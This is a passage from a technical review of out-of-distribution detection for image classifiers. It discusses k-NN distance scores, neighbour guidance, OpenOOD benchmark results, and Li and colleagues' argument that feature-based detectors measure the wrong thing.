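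Most of the improvement on ResNet-50 comes from weighting the stored images by confidence. The guidance term alone had an FPR95 of 30.3%, compared with 42.7% for the k-NN distance. Multiplying the energy score by the ordinary k-NN score gave 33.5%. The weighting favours typical training images as neighbours and reduces the influence of outliers.

Park and colleagues give a weak argument that their score stays low for OOD inputs far from the data. They prove that the score is at most zero if the input's unit-length features are at least 2 away from every stored vector. Two unit vectors are 2 apart only if they point in opposite directions, so all the stored vectors would have to be identical. A distance of at least √2 from every stored vector would be enough, because all the cosines would then be zero or negative. But ReLU features are that far apart only if the input shares no active feature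 with any stored image.

The score can grow without limit along a ray. If the top class score grows in proportion to α, so does the energy score, while the guidance term levels off because it depends only on the direction of the input's features. Unless the guidance term approaches zero, a sufficiently distant input on such a ray gets a higher score than any training image. Neighbour guidance improves detection on photographs but does not correct the ReLU network's behaviour far from the training data.

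### Changing which features to store or compare

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also addresses outliers among the training images. The detector accepts a small region around a training image with extreme features, and OOD images may fall in that region. The method identifies such features and moves them towards the centre, where most training features lie.

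Another variant, in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, searches for neighbours only among training images of the predicted class. If the network classifies an image as a cat, the detector measures its distance only to stored cat images. The paper also tests a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, so that the length of the feature vectors has some influence.

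None of these changes prevents feature collapse, because they can only rearrange or select features that the network has already computed.

### Standing on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared 40 detection methods using the same networks and test sets, and tuned the methods on separate validation images. The table shows AUROCs for five scores that use an ordinary trained classifier. ASH removes many activations in a late layer before computing its score.

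| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| k-NN distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
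| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The k-NN distance detects far-OOD images better than softmax confidence does on all three datasets. It is also better on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.824 against 0.778. It ranks seventh for far-OOD detection among the 19 scores of this type with results on ImageNet-1K.

Near-OOD results depend on the dataset. The k-NN distance is the best of these scores on CIFAR-10 but ranks 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K, five points below plain softmax confidence. Park and colleagues' claim that distances miss near-OOD images therefore fits ImageNet but not CIFAR-10. The difference may be because CIFAR-10's ten classes leave large gaps between their clusters of features, while ImageNet-1K's thousand classes leave little room for an unfamiliar image to be far from every cluster.

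Zhang and colleagues also defined "near" and "far" differently for the two datasets. For CIFAR, they grouped the test sets mainly by subject matter. For ImageNet, they grouped them by how difficult they were for detectors, so low near-OOD scores on ImageNet are partly a result of the grouping.

These rankings date from 2023, and OpenOOD's public leaderboard accepts new entries. The weakness remained with better features in Khanna and colleagues' 2025 tests on DINOv2, where the k-NN distance had a lower near-OOD AUROC than the relative Mahalanobis distance on all four datasets.

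Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which blurred, noisy or redrawn images of known classes count as in-distribution. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points. Many detectors evidently flag unusual styles as well as unknown subjects. A program that withholds the classifier's label whenever such a detector flags an image would therefore withhold some correct labels for drawings and blurred photographs.

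### The objection that feature distance measures the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment of this kind can make such detectors reliable. A distance detector measures whether an input's features are unlike those of the training images, but the goal is to determine whether the input came from a different source. Training a classifier does not require it to learn features that reveal this. For example, a classifier trained to separate cats from trucks may not learn features that separate cats from dogs.

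A ResNet-18 trained to distinguish the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. When it was tested on images of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To estimate how much of the problem comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images. A real detector never has the OOD images in advance, so they treat this classifier's performance as an upper limit for feature-based methods. It could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of related images from other classes.

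Features that do not help detect a particular OOD set also reduce performance on it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so one cannot tell which features to keep without knowing the OOD source.

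Combining scores did not reliably help either. Adding softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis distance improved texture detection for some networks, but had no clear advantage on the other two OOD sets. This is a reason to be cautious about neighbour guidance too, because Park and colleagues' results are averages over five sets that include textures.

### Density and the choice of OOD source

Li and colleagues also object to the use of density. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD depend on p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution), and the density of the training data is only the denominator. In their example, in-distribution and OOD values follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The in-distribution density is the same at −2 and 2, but if both sources are equally common, a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be in-distribution as OOD. Ranking inputs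 by their exact in-distribution density gives an AUROC of 0.855, whereas ranking them from smallest to largest, with larger values treated as more likely to be OOD, gives 0.921.

Sun and colleagues' theory predates this objection but contains a possible reply. They assume that OOD features are spread evenly over the parts of feature space where training features are rare. This makes the numerator constant there, and they prove that a threshold on the k-NN distance then makes the same decisions as Bayes' rule with the estimated densities. An even spread is a reasonable default if we know nothing about the OOD source. The experiment with principal components gives this some support, since tuning the features to one OOD source made the detector worse on others.

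But the assumption is about features, and the features of real OOD images need not be evenly spread. In the three-class experiment, the dogs' features all fell among the cats' features, where the theory assumes there are no OOD inputs. The reply therefore justifies the k-NN distance when the features separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which Li and colleagues say we cannot expect.

The experiments do not test the k-NN distance. Any detector that uses only the features fails when they overlap, but the ten-point loss from irrelevant features was measured only for the Mahalanobis distance. The k-NN distance also adds up differences over all the features, so irrelevant features probably hurt it too, by an unknown amount.

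The linear classifier is not a strict upper limit on a nearest-neighbour detector's performance either. Suppose that the in-distribution features are at −1 and 1 and the OOD features are at 0. No linear score can rank the OOD features above both groups of training features, so the best AUROC a linear classifier can reach is 0.5. The 1-NN distance is 0 for the training features and 1 for the OOD features, which gives an AUROC of 1. Linear classifiers are much more powerful with hundreds of features, so the difference may be small in practice, but a neighbour search could avoid some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

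Larger networks trained on more varied images reduce the overlap, because they learn features that a narrow classifier would not need. Li and colleagues agree that this generally improves detection. But even with the largest DINOv2 model, their linear classifier was more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of the six practical detectors they tried did worse.
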